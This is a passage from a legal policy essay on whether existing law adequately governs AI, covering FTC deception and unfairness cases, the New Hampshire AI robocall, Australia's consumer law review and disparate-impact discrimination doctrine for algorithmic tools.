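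Lawrence Lessig, then a law professor at Harvard, answered Easterbrook in a 1999 article, *The Law of the Horse: What Cyberlaw Might Teach*. He agreed that lawyers should look for general principles, and thought cyberspace revealed one they had neglected. Law constrains behavior, but so do social norms, prices and the way a place is built, which Lessig called architecture. In a physical shop, a child who tries to buy pornography looks like a child, so a law against selling it to children more or less works. The same law worked much less well on the early internet, which did not reveal a visitor's age. This difference came from software design choices that a government could require people to change.

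Lessig's argument fits Reed's case better than Easterbrook's does. Discrimination law depends on someone being able to find out how a landlord reached a decision. A human landlord can testify, but a screening tool leaves a usable record only if its designer made it keep one. The Fair Housing Act's ban on discrimination does not require designers to do that. A legislature that wants this evidence may have to require it, but the requirement need not mention AI. Federal rules already require employers to keep hiring records, however they hire.

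### Where the free-market camp and the critics part

The two camps agree that existing law covers AI, but disagree about how hard anyone should use it.

Dickinson distrusts enforcers as well as legislators. No agency can pursue every violation, and he thinks politics and self-interest influence which ones officials choose. He quotes Justice Robert Jackson's warning that a prosecutor "will pick people he thinks he should get". Khan, by contrast, wants enforcers to pursue the largest AI companies and, where the evidence supports it, their chief executives. Dickinson's worry is reasonable, but it applies to broad old statutes at least as much as to narrow new ones. A ban on "unfair" practices gives an official far more room to choose a target than a rule that a company must file a report within fifteen days.

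The disagreement about discrimination is easier to miss, because nearly everyone says that civil rights law covers algorithms. The International Center for Law & Economics gives an example of AI misuse that the law should punish, in which a real-estate developer "intentionally used AI tools to screen out individuals" by protected characteristics. This is disparate treatment, and hardly anyone defends it. The critics worry at least as much about disparate impact, which requires no intent. Opponents of disparate-impact claims reply that the threat of such claims pushes companies to balance their results by race.

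One example does not prove that the center rejects disparate impact. The Trump administration's hostility to it is clearer. In *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, Sequeira (2026) reports that a federal proposal in July singled out Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", which the state had already repealed. So two people can both say "civil rights law applies to AI" while one has a much smaller body of law in mind.

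The free-market camp is divided over private lawsuits. Judges can adapt the common law only if injured people sue, so Dickinson's theory depends on such lawsuits. Business groups that use similar arguments have long opposed new private rights of action. Dickinson is also less enthusiastic about compensation than Teachout, who wants much stronger rights to sue. When an AI system injures someone and no fault can be proven, Dickinson suggests private insurance as the more efficient answer, though he leaves open liability without fault. Anyone who opposes new statutes, active agencies and easier lawsuits all at once has to explain how the law would adapt.

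### The case for statutes written for AI

Supporters of AI-specific statutes mostly accept that general law applies, but they complain that it acts late, leaves companies unsure what they must do, and gives regulators no routine access to AI systems.

In *The Next Frontier in AI Regulation Is Procedure*, Arnold and Musser (2023) concede that "the skeptics have a point" about how much existing law covers, then ask why it had done so little. One reason they give is that agencies are cautious about applying broad old powers to new technology. In 2002 the FTC first claimed that failing to protect customers' data could be an unfair or deceptive practice. It brought cases against dozens of companies over the following decade, but no court explicitly confirmed its power to do so until *FTC v. Wyndham* in 2015. The court treated the agency's earlier cases and informal statements as fair notice to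 companies of what the law required.

Arnold and Musser suspect that the FTC learned from this to publish guidance first and sue later. That is fair to companies but slow. Thirteen years passed between the first data-security claim and the ruling, and ChatGPT only turned four in November 2026. The FTC has moved faster on AI in some areas. Arnold and Musser wrote in August 2023 that it had yet to accuse any specific AI company of breaking the law, and its complaint against IntelliVision came sixteen months later. But that complaint was about advertising, where the FTC has the most experience and the rules are clearest.

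Existing duties can also be vague. A duty to take reasonable care does not specify which tests a developer must run before releasing a model. Courts usually fill in such details over a long series of cases, and until they do, even a careless company can claim to have complied. A statute can set out which tests to run, which records to keep or which deadlines to meet. Dickinson would object that the required tests will soon be out of date. That is a fair objection to detailed technical standards, but a weaker one to a duty to report accidents.

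The complaint about access is partly right. The FTC can demand documents from AI companies, but it has no general right to examine a model before release or to be told about a dangerous failure that injured nobody.

However, Arnold and Musser's remedies do not depend on AI-specific law. They want legislators to reconsider who can sue, who bears the burden of proof, and how enforcers get evidence that companies hold. They draw on reforms made for older technologies. States replaced most lawsuits over workplace injuries with administrative systems that paid workers without proof of fault. Congress later let citizens sue polluters in the 1970s and let consumers sue over robocalls and junk faxes in 1991. Legislators could adopt similar reforms for discrimination or consumer fraud without defining AI. The article is therefore a strong argument for new law, but less so for law specific to AI.

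A more direct argument for AI-specific rules starts from what is technically new. Selbst and three co-authors compare generative AI with predictive AI, which developers train for one task, such as forecasting whether a borrower will repay. Policymakers designed many of the past decade's AI rules, including audits and impact assessments, with predictive systems in mind. The paper finds four differences:

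1. Generative AI is general and adaptable. The same model can write children's stories, draft contracts and rank job applicants, so it has no single purpose for a rule to address.
2. It is hard to evaluate. An auditor can check a loan model against borrowers who repaid or defaulted, but a general model has no such answer key, and its behavior changes with how people prompt and adapt it.
3. It raises new legal concerns. Loan scores rarely defamed anyone, reproduced a copyrighted drawing or explained how to make a weapon. Each of these problems has its own body of law and its own experts.
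4. Its value chain is distributed. The company that trains a model may know nothing about the product another company builds with it, so harms are harder to foresee and responsibility is harder to divide.

These differences strain general law and also undermine earlier AI rules. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to assess before release whether a model could cause critical harm. Selbst and his co-authors doubt that anyone can do this well without knowing how people will use the model. They mainly recommend regulating uses and effects, whatever technology produces them, which puts them closer to Easterbrook than a reader might expect.

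They would allow rules based on a model's technical features only when technology-neutral rules are demonstrably impractical, when the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and when the rule's benefits outweigh its harms. The best candidates for such rules are help with biological weapons and loss of control over advanced systems, because a lawsuit afterward could not undo the damage. The economist Steven Shavell's general comparison of liability and regulation supports the same conclusion.

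### What the statutes and proposals add

The European Union's AI Act has the widest scope. It bans some uses, such as social scoring. It requires providers of "high-risk" systems, including many that companies use for hiring and credit, to manage risks, keep logs and allow for human oversight before anyone is harmed. Makers of general-purpose models must document them and publish a summary of their training data, much as Gebru and Bender had asked in 2023, and the European Commission can evaluate those models itself. The bans have applied since February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models since August 2025. The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, but the Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. By October, Chisholm was citing the delay as a reason for Americans to go slowly.

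Colorado's 2026 act mainly adds information requirements. Besides the notices and human review that Reed could request, it requires developers to tell their customers about a tool's intended uses, known harmful uses, limitations and types of training data. Both developers and deployers must keep compliance records for at least three years. According to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the act also establishes how courts allocate fault between developers and deployers in discrimination suits under existing law. But legislators dropped the most ambitious part of the 2024 version, a duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) points out.

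A lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI could still delay the act's January start, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm. In late October the state was still taking comments on draft rules. The attorney general's office had said it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects that this promise is not binding and asks for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. EPIC, the privacy group, testified that many of the draft rules would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility. The act was meant to replace vague duties with specific ones, but officials will have considerable discretion when it takes effect.

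California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties and must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within fifteen days, and the law protects employees who raise safety concerns. Consumer-protection law could already punish a company for lying about its safety plan, but SB 53 requires large developers to have one.

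Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. It resembles SB 53 but shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours and creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services. A report within three days could let officials act while a problem is still spreading, whereas a lawsuit would usually reveal it months or years later.

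Amodei's proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) goes furthest. It calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs, and government power to block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. General law has no close equivalent. A court can order a company to stop doing something dangerous, but someone first has to bring a case and show that harm is likely. The plan is not law, and Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture".

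Congress has considered similar powers. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would also impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. A House draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would preempt state laws for three years (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, Roll Call, 2026). Depending on their final wording, such bills could displace SB 53 and the RAISE Act. A federal statute with weak duties and broad preemption would leave the public with less protection than before, which is the trade Teachout warns against.

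### The trouble with defining AI

AI-specific statutes also depend on a definition of AI that people will dispute and companies will try to avoid. The International Center for Law & Economics complained that the original proposal for the EU's AI Act could cover office applications and spam filters. The final text is narrower: it covers systems that infer from their inputs how to produce an output, and its preamble excludes simpler traditional software. The center's deeper objection is that a ban on AI predictive policing would not stop the practice itself if police could get most of the same results from public data and a spreadsheet.

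Colorado's exemption for simple spreadsheets creates a similar problem. A landlord who ranks applicants with a crude spreadsheet formula might escape duties that apply to a landlord who buys a well-tested screening tool, even if the formula is less fair. Joshua Landau, a lawyer for a technology trade group, similarly warned that separate rules for AI and human conduct would create loopholes (Whipple, 2023, *Congress Should Not Create AI-Specific Regulation, Say Techies*). He made an exception for laws that settle who is liable when AI is involved.

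SB 53's computing threshold is much clearer, but it measures the wrong thing, because computing operations don't in themselves harm anyone and developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer of them. Selbst and his co-authors compare the threshold to EU rules on genetically modified crops, which targeted one laboratory technique. Seed producers turned instead to chemicals and radiation that cause random mutations, and the resulting crops may be no safer.

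A clear definition can also draw attention away from better remedies. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues study proposals for disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. One of their examples is the fear that language models will help people make biological weapons. They questioned how much the models added to what was already in libraries, a doubt that is weaker now that models are far more capable. But they also noted that officials could control laboratories and suppliers of materials, and that smaller AI systems of other kinds can design toxic chemicals. A license for language models would not cover the laboratories, the suppliers or the smaller systems. They view adverse event reporting more favorably, which means telling the government when an AI system fails dangerously.

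But legislators often regulate contested categories. Courts still argue about what counts as a "security", and few people see that as a reason to repeal securities law. General law also uses contested words, such as "unfair" and "reasonable". A definition needs to be more precise when its legal consequences are heavier. Covering a few harmless systems by mistake matters little if a statute only requires companies to report serious incidents, but it could keep a small company out of the market if the statute requires a license to train or sell a model.

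## Fraud, deception and unfair practices

The meanings of "unfair" and "deceptive" are also contested, but the FTC has published its interpretation of each. The critics' argument should be strongest here, because when a company lies to its customers, the lie itself causes the harm, and it matters little whether the lie is about a vitamin pill or a neural network.

### What each claim requires

Fraud is the hardest of these claims to prove. Alexi's *What are the elements of a fraud?* quotes a California appeals court's list of five elements: a misrepresentation, knowledge that it is false, intent to make someone rely on it, justifiable reliance, and damages. The Illinois Courts' model jury instruction has a similar list for claims that fraud led someone to sign a contract. It accepts reckless disregard for the truth in place of knowledge, but requires "clear and convincing evidence", a higher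 standard than most civil claims must meet.

A criminal who clones a grandson's voice to ask his grandparent for bail money satisfies every element of fraud once the grandparent pays. Fraud is harder to establish when a chatbot invents a refund policy. The customer may believe the answer and lose money, but there is probably no fraud unless somebody at the company knew the answer was false or ignored plain signs that the chatbot made things up.

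Deception under section 5 has no such mental-state requirement. In a policy statement sent to Congress, the FTC (1983) set out three elements:

1. There is a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead.
2. It would mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances. If a company aims its sales pitch at a particular group, such as children or the terminally ill, the test is how an ordinary member of that group would react.
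3. It is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what people buy or do.

The FTC does not have to find anyone the claim fooled. It presumes that express claims are material, reasoning that companies advertise what they think buyers care about. It does not challenge puffery, meaning obvious exaggeration that nobody takes seriously. But when one company called its television antenna an "electronic miracle", the FTC refused to treat the phrase as puffery because it accompanied other grossly exaggerated claims and made them more believable.

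The statement also says the FTC will look closely before suing over cheap products that people buy often and can easily judge, since a seller who lies about those loses repeat business. Many AI products are hard to judge. For example, someone who gets a contract from a chatbot may not find out for years whether it was any good.

A practice that injures people can be unfair even if it doesn't mislead them. Under 15 U.S.C. § 45(n), the FTC can call a practice unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. Congress wrote this test into the statute in 1994. The FTC can consider established public policy as evidence, but cannot make it the main reason for its decision.

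The test comes largely from a 1980 letter in which the FTC told two senators that it was "not concerned with trivial or merely speculative harms". But a small harm to many people can be substantial, and so can a significant risk of concrete harm. Emotional harm ordinarily doesn't count, which could matter for chatbots that distress their users. The words "likely to cause" also let the FTC act before anyone is hurt, if it can show that the danger is more than speculative.

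The FTC's 2023 case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid is the clearest example of unfairness law applied to AI. For years, Rite Aid stores used facial recognition to spot suspected shoplifters. The FTC alleged that the company had no reasonable safeguards against false matches, and that employees had followed, searched or publicly accused innocent customers. Shoppers could hardly avoid an injury from a system they did not know about. Rite Aid settled, and the order barred it from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. The FTC won this remedy, which is much stronger than a corrected advertisement, without any statute on facial recognition.

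### False claims about what an AI product does

On September 25, 2024, the FTC announced five cases under the name Operation AI Comply. The best known was against DoNotPay, which sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". DoNotPay promised that customers could sue for assault without a lawyer and that it would replace a $200 billion legal industry. According to the complaint, the company never tested whether its chatbot's work matched a human lawyer's, and it employed no attorneys. It also offered to check a small business's website for hundreds of legal violations using only the customer's email address.

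DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000, to warn people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the service's limits, and to stop claiming without evidence that the service could substitute for a professional. The commissioners, including Ferguson, voted 5–0 to approve the case.

Three of the other cases involved schemes that used AI as a selling point for online stores. The operators of Ascend Ecom charged tens of thousands of dollars for stores on sites such as Amazon and Walmart, which they said their "cutting edge" AI tools would make profitable. The FTC said consumers lost at least $25 million. FBA Machine, which the FTC had first sued that June, cost its customers more than $15.9 million. Ecommerce Empire Builders took as much as $35,000 from people who wanted to own a store. Federal courts halted all three schemes and put them under receivers. By mid-2025, the FTC had obtained orders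 that permanently banned the operators of Ascend and Ecommerce Empire Builders from selling business opportunities and required them to hand over assets for refunds, according to an update to *FTC Cracks Down on Deceptive AI Claims and Schemes* (Werner, 2024).

The law firm Arnold & Porter (2024) judged that four of the five cases "fit squarely within the FTC's enforcement tradition", which seems right. The complaints against the store sellers would have been much the same if the sellers had credited their profits to something other than AI. The cases are good evidence that mentioning AI protects nobody from a fraud or deception charge. They are much weaker evidence of how well the law handles AI systems that work but still cause harm.

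The law also protects investors from false claims about AI. Orrick's *FTC Targets Unfair or Deceptive AI Practices With Five New Enforcement Actions* (2024) notes that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Justice Department were also pursuing companies over such claims. In March 2024 the SEC settled with two investment advisers, Delphia, which paid $225,000, and Global Predictions, which paid $175,000. Delphia had said that it used machine learning on its clients' data to pick investments, but the SEC found that it had no such capability. Global Predictions had called itself the first regulated AI financial advisor. Neither company admitted or denied the findings. The law on investment advisers punishes careless misstatements as well as deliberate ones, so the SEC did not need to show intent to deceive.

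Criminal fraud charges require proof of intent. In April 2025 federal prosecutors and the SEC accused Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, of raising more than $42 million by falsely claiming that AI completed customers' purchases. The indictment alleges that contractors in the Philippines did the work by hand and that the app's automation rate was effectively zero. Such a claim is unusually easy to test. Proving that a founder lied by calling a working model "reliable" or "safe" would be much harder.

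Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold software that summarizes patients' records for hospital staff, and at least four large Texas hospitals used it. Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, meaning that the software almost never made up anything dangerous. Texas attorney general Ken Paxton investigated under the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act and concluded that the figures were probably inaccurate. In a September 2024 settlement, Pieces agreed to explain how it calculates any such figure and to tell customers about known harmful uses of its products. It paid no penalty and denied wrongdoing.

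The settlement helped hospitals, because an error rate is useless to a buyer who doesn't know how the seller calculated it. But the Texas statute doesn't say how often a medical summary may be wrong, and Paxton would have had a much weaker case if Pieces had published no error rate. A seller that makes no claims still faces some legal risk, because the FTC's policy statement treats every sale as an implied promise that the product is fit for its purpose, and leaving out an important fact can also be deceptive. However, someone has to decide what "fit" means for software that is right nearly all the time, and few enforcers have tried so far.

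In 2026, the focus of state cases has shifted from companies' claims about their chatbots to the chatbots' claims about themselves. PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026), which summarizes an analysis by the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, reports that attorneys general are scrutinizing products that pose as substitutes for lawyers, doctors and financial advisers. Its landmark example is Pennsylvania's action against Character.AI, a company whose users talk to invented characters. Professional licensing laws forbid unlicensed people to present themselves as doctors, so a state may not have to prove that a chatbot's advice was bad.

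### The New Hampshire robocall

The law has also had to deal with people deliberately using AI to deceive the public. On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters got a phone call in what sounded like President Biden's voice. The call used Biden's catchphrase, "What a bunch of malarkey", and urged them to save their vote for November. The caller ID pointed to a prominent local Democrat.

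Steven Kramer, a political consultant from New Orleans, admitted that he was behind the fake Biden robocalls. He had worked for Dean Phillips, who was running against Biden, though the Phillips campaign denied any involvement. A street magician told NBC News that Kramer had hired him to make the recording, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025).

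The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) responded within three weeks. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice" without the recipient's consent. On February 8 the commissioners ruled unanimously that an AI-generated voice is "artificial", so the act restricts calls that use one.

The ruling supports relying on old law, though not exactly on general law, because the 1991 act is itself a statute about a technology. It aged well because its drafters described the nuisance (a voice with no live person speaking) and did not specify the equipment. People drafting AI statutes could learn from that as easily as people who oppose such statutes.

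However, the FCC fined Kramer for falsifying the caller ID with intent to cause harm, which the Truth in Caller ID Act forbids, and not for using a fake voice. A human impressionist who used the same false number could have received the same fine. The FCC proposed the $6 million penalty, its first involving generative AI according to Fortune (2024), in May 2024 and imposed the full amount that September.

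The FCC also pursued Lingo Telecom, the company that transmitted the calls. Lingo had labeled them with the highest level of trust in the industry's caller ID system, which made other carriers less likely to block them. The FCC first sought $2 million, and Lingo settled for $1 million in August 2024 (WBUR, 2024). Lingo had to pay because telephone companies have a specific duty to check who is calling, even though it did not write the message or choose the voice.

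New Hampshire prosecutors had less success. Kramer went on trial in June 2025 on eleven felony counts of voter suppression and eleven counts of impersonating a candidate, and the jury acquitted him on all of them. He had told the jury that he meant the calls as a warning about the dangers of AI.

Jurors do not have to give reasons, so nobody outside the jury room can be sure why they acquitted Kramer, the consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden. The defense had argued that the New Hampshire primary was not a real election, because the Democratic National Committee had refused to sanction it after a dispute over the primary calendar. It also argued that Kramer could not have impersonated a candidate, since the recording never gave Biden's name and Biden had not entered the race, though he won it on write-in votes. Ramer (2025), in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls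 mimicking Biden*, writes that prosecutors took the message to suggest that people who voted in the primary could not vote in November. The recording did not say this explicitly, which made the prosecutors' reading easier for the defense to dispute.

None of these arguments depended on AI. The state's laws covered a cloned voice as readily as a human one, but a jury applying the reasonable-doubt standard did not convict a man who admitted making the calls. Those who think existing law is enough can cite the FCC's proposed $6 million fine, though the agency announced it four months after the primary, and the Justice Department will have to sue Kramer if he refuses to pay.

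### Rytr and the makers of general tools

Most people who deceive others with AI use software that somebody else built. Section 5 can also apply to the builder under the "means and instrumentalities" theory, under which a company breaks the law if it gives others the means to mislead the public. The FTC tried this theory in the fifth case of its 2024 sweep.

Rytr sold an AI writing assistant, and one of its many functions generated testimonials and reviews. According to the FTC's complaint, a subscriber could type a few words and get a detailed review, with specific claims that had no basis in what the subscriber had typed. Some subscribers had produced tens of thousands of reviews. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the FTC alleged that the function's "likely only use" was to help people post fake reviews. Rytr settled without a fine and agreed to stop offering any service for writing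 reviews. The commission voted 3–2, with Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak dissenting.

On December 22, 2025, the agency undid the settlement. By then Ferguson was chairman, and the two remaining commissioners, both Republicans, voted 2–0. In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, they say that a supplier can be liable for its customers' deception in at least three situations:

- It supplies the deceptive marketing material itself.
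- Its product is inherently deceptive.
- It knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the product to break the law.

They conclude that Rytr fits none of them. The complaint did not allege that Rytr wrote deceptive marketing for anyone. It conceded that the tool had an honest use, since a real customer could start from a generated draft and correct it. Although Rytr's records showed that some people generated reviews in bulk, the complaint did not allege that any false review had been published, or that Rytr knew of one. Ferguson had argued that under the majority's 2024 theory, the makers of pencils, typewriters and billboards would be guilty too.

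The unfairness charge failed for similar reasons. The commissioners found that the complaint did not adequately allege substantial injury and gave no evidence about the tool's benefits, asserting only that the tool had almost no legitimate use.

The pencil comparison is a little too easy because Rytr can add details its user never supplied, such as a story about a shampoo curing a dog's rash when the user has written only "dog shampoo". The order also let Rytr keep selling everything except the review service. But the dissenters were right about the missing evidence. The FTC could have looked for Rytr's output on shopping sites or asked whether the company had received complaints, and its case would have been much harder to dismiss with those facts.

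The case therefore marks a limit, which applies with more force to general models than to Rytr. A chatbot that can write a fake review can also write a wedding speech or a cover letter, so it isn't inherently deceptive. Its maker knows that some users are dishonest, but on the commissioners' account the supplier has to know, or have reason to know, what the particular customer will do. A company that left an account open after its own security staff had flagged it for running scams would be in a different position, and so might one that advertised its product to scammers. The Supreme Court held in *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), a copyright case that Ferguson cited, that a company that promotes its product for an illegal use can be liable even though the product also has legal uses.

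No court ruled on any of this, because Rytr settled in 2024 and consented to the reversal in 2025. A future commission could therefore adopt the broader theory again, and state officials are free to try it under their own statutes. The dissents predate the present administration, so politics alone does not explain the reversal, but it did affect the procedure. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the FTC to review its past orders and, where appropriate, set aside any that "unduly burden AI innovation", and the law blog Inside Privacy calls the Rytr decision the first result of that instruction. The commissioners reasoned that an AI company deserves the same treatment as a pencil company, although they did so in a review prompted by a policy specific to AI.

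People who post fake reviews remain liable. An FTC rule that took effect in October 2024 bans businesses from creating, buying or selling reviews attributed to people who don't exist, whether a human or a program writes them.

### Refunds and fines

Victims do not always get their money back when the FTC wins a deception case. For decades the agency sued directly in federal court under section 13(b) of its statute, which allows "a permanent injunction", and judges also ordered refunds. The Supreme Court unanimously ended that practice in April 2021, when it reversed a district court's order that the payday lender Scott Tucker pay $1.27 billion, according to Justia's *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2021). One of the Court's reasons was that section 13(b) refers only to injunctions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*.

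The FTC can still get refunds, but more slowly. As Cleary Gottlieb's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) explains, it must first obtain a cease-and-desist order in its own administrative proceeding. It must then go to court under section 19 and show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent, which it doesn't have to show to prove deception. An AI company that honestly overrated its product might therefore have to change its advertising but be allowed to keep what it had earned.

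If a company has broken one of the FTC's formal rules, section 19 lets the agency ask a court for refunds at once. One such rule covers people who sell business opportunities, which helps with schemes like Ascend's. No equivalent rule covers exaggerated claims about what a chatbot can do. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000, but a company that refused to settle could have made the FTC go through a slower process to seek the money.

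Fines are limited too. A company that breaks section 5 for the first time generally pays no civil penalty. The FTC can seek one if the company violates an existing order, knowingly breaks a formal rule, or does something it knows the FTC has already condemned in an order against someone else. Consent orders don't count for that last condition, and nearly all the AI cases have ended in settlements, so they give the FTC very little to use against the next company. State attorneys general can often seek penalties and refunds under their own laws, which reduces the effect of *AMG*.

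Australia's law is tougher on this point. In 2022 a federal court there ordered the hotel comparison site Trivago to pay A$44.7 million for misleading customers. Trivago had presented its top offers as the cheapest or best available, but its ranking algorithm gave weight to how much each booking site paid per click.

### Australia checks whether its law fits AI

The Australian government is one of the few to have formally examined whether existing law is sufficient for AI, at least for consumer law. Its Treasury asked for submissions in late 2024 and published its *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law* (2025) a year later. The main finding is that the law's broad principles are "generally well adapted" to AI. The review also concludes that the consumer regulator needs no new powers because of AI, and that Australians have protection similar to, and sometimes better than, what consumers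 have in the EU, the UK and Singapore.

Australian law bans misleading conduct in trade even when a business acts honestly and reasonably. Some submitters thought this was harsh on small firms whose chatbots hallucinate, but the Treasury declined to change the rule. In its example, a small business pays $1,000 a month for an off-the-shelf customer service chatbot that misleads customers. The business is liable to them, but it is also a consumer of the chatbot, so it can claim against the supplier if the fault made the chatbot unfit for its purpose. This division of liability is sensible, though it depends on a small company being willing to bring a claim against a large one.

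A shop's chatbot that recommends appliances from the shop's own range does not mislead customers by failing to mention that a competitor is cheaper, but it may mislead them if the shop lets them think the chatbot compares prices everywhere.

The review's largest doubt is about the distinction between goods and services, which is much older than AI. Australian consumer law gives buyers different guarantees for each, and its special regime for safety defects makes only manufacturers of goods liable. In a 2016 case against the video game company Valve, a court held that downloaded software counts as goods but that some of the accompanying data may not. Few customers could tell whether a chatbot subscription is a good or a service. The Treasury suggests adding digital products to the statutory definition of goods and clarifying who counts as their manufacturer. It rejected a separate category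 for digital products because courts would then have to distinguish three categories instead of two.

Andrew Leigh, the assistant minister responsible, welcomed the findings in the Australian Treasury's *Review confirms consumer law protects Australians in the age of artificial intelligence* (2025) and said that the law needed "only minor tweaks". The review is probably the best official support anywhere for the view that existing law is enough. But the government was also planning a general ban on unfair trading practices, penalties for businesses that refuse customers a remedy, and a duty of care for digital platforms, and the review cites all of these as reasons for confidence. It also relies largely on submissions from businesses, lawyers and consumer groups, because Australian courts had decided very few cases about AI.

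Its scope was also narrow. Most submitters did not want consumer law to cover discrimination or privacy. For people whom an AI system treats worse because of race, sex, age or disability, the Treasury simply points to Australia's discrimination acts.

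## Discrimination by automated decisions

Discrimination law in Australia, the European Union and the United States recognizes two main kinds of claim. Disparate treatment, called direct discrimination in Australia and Europe, means treating someone worse because of a protected trait such as race, sex or age. Disparate impact, called indirect discrimination there, means using a neutral rule or tool that disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification, whatever the intent.

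An employer that rejects every application from a woman commits disparate treatment, whether a clerk or a program rejects them. A rule that warehouse workers must be six feet tall doesn't mention sex, but it would exclude nearly all women, so disparate-impact law would require the employer to show that the job needs tall people. The US Supreme Court first allowed disparate-impact claims in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). A North Carolina power company had required a high school diploma and passing scores on two general tests for its better jobs. The requirements kept out most Black workers, and the company could not show that they were related to the work. In 1991 Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on job discrimination.

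Most disputes about algorithms concern disparate impact, because a model has no motives and its developers usually just want accurate predictions. Many developers remove race and sex from the data. If the model still rejects Black applicants more often than white ones, a plaintiff will rarely find anyone who intended that result.

### How an impact case proceeds

Under Title VII, the burden of proof moves back and forth between the two sides:

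1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a significant statistical disparity between groups.
2. The employer must then prove that the practice is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity".
3. If it does, the applicant can still win by identifying an alternative that would serve the employer's purpose with less disparity, provided that the employer refuses to adopt it.

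Housing cases follow a similar pattern. Age cases are easier for employers to defend, because they need only show that they relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

A plaintiff must normally name "a particular practice," but the 1991 amendment lets them challenge a whole decision process as one practice if its elements cannot be separated for analysis. Congress did not write this clause with neural networks in mind, but it suits them well when nobody can tell which of a model's thousands of inputs caused the disparity.

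Suppose an employer's screening tool passes 60% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants. The second rate is 75% of the first. Under guidelines that federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below four-fifths (80%) generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The guideline is a rule of thumb for deciding which cases deserve attention, and courts do not have to follow it. Courts also ask whether chance could explain the gap, which depends on how many people applied. Many look for a gap of more than about two standard deviations, which chance alone would produce roughly one time in twenty.

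| Applicants in each group | Selection rates | Ratio | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60% and 45% | 0.75 | 0.9 |
| 200 | 60% and 45% | 0.75 | 3.0 |
| 2,000 | 60% and 49% | 0.82 | 7.0 |

With twenty applicants in each group, the tool fails the four-fifths test, but the difference is only three people and could easily be due to chance. With two hundred in each group, chance is a poor explanation. In the last row, the tool passes the test even though the gap is almost certainly not due to chance. A vendor's claim that its product "meets the four-fifths rule" is therefore weaker than it seems, especially if the product screens large numbers of people.

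The ratio also depends on which outcome one counts. If a lender approves 98% of one group and 90% of another, the approval ratio is a comfortable 0.92, but people in the less favored group are five times as likely to be refused.

Even a large, statistically significant gap proves only that the groups fared differently. The plaintiff still has to show that the tool caused it and rule out other causes, such as recruiters who ignored the scores. An employer who can justify the tool may keep using it despite the gap, unless someone identifies a less discriminatory alternative.

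### Barocas and Selbst on the justification step

Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst's 2016 article *Big Data's Disparate Impact* is the standard account of why this law might fail to address discrimination by algorithms. It describes several ways in which data mining, the search for useful patterns in large datasets, can disadvantage a group without anyone intending it.

A developer must first decide what to predict. No database records who is "a good employee", so the developer picks something measurable, such as sales or length of service, and some choices favor one group over another. A model can also reproduce bias in past decisions. In the 1980s, St George's Hospital Medical School in London used a program designed to imitate its earlier admissions decisions, which had disfavored women and applicants with non-European names. The data may also cover some groups poorly, or lack the details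 needed to tell reliable people from unreliable ones within a group. Finally, seemingly neutral facts such as a postcode can stand in for race, even if the developer removes race from the data.

Employers could also do any of this on purpose and use the model to conceal their intent, which Barocas and Selbst call masking. That would be ordinary disparate treatment, though hard to detect.

Barocas and Selbst's most worrying point concerns the employer's defense. Courts often accept a hiring test as job related if its scores predict performance at work, and data mining is designed to find predictors. A retailer, for example, might use a model that forecasts who will stay for a year. The model marks down applicants with long commutes, who in that city are mostly Black because of decades of segregated housing. The forecast is accurate, and staff turnover costs the retailer money. Unless a plaintiff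 can show that the pattern is spurious, they write, Title VII "would appear to bless its use".

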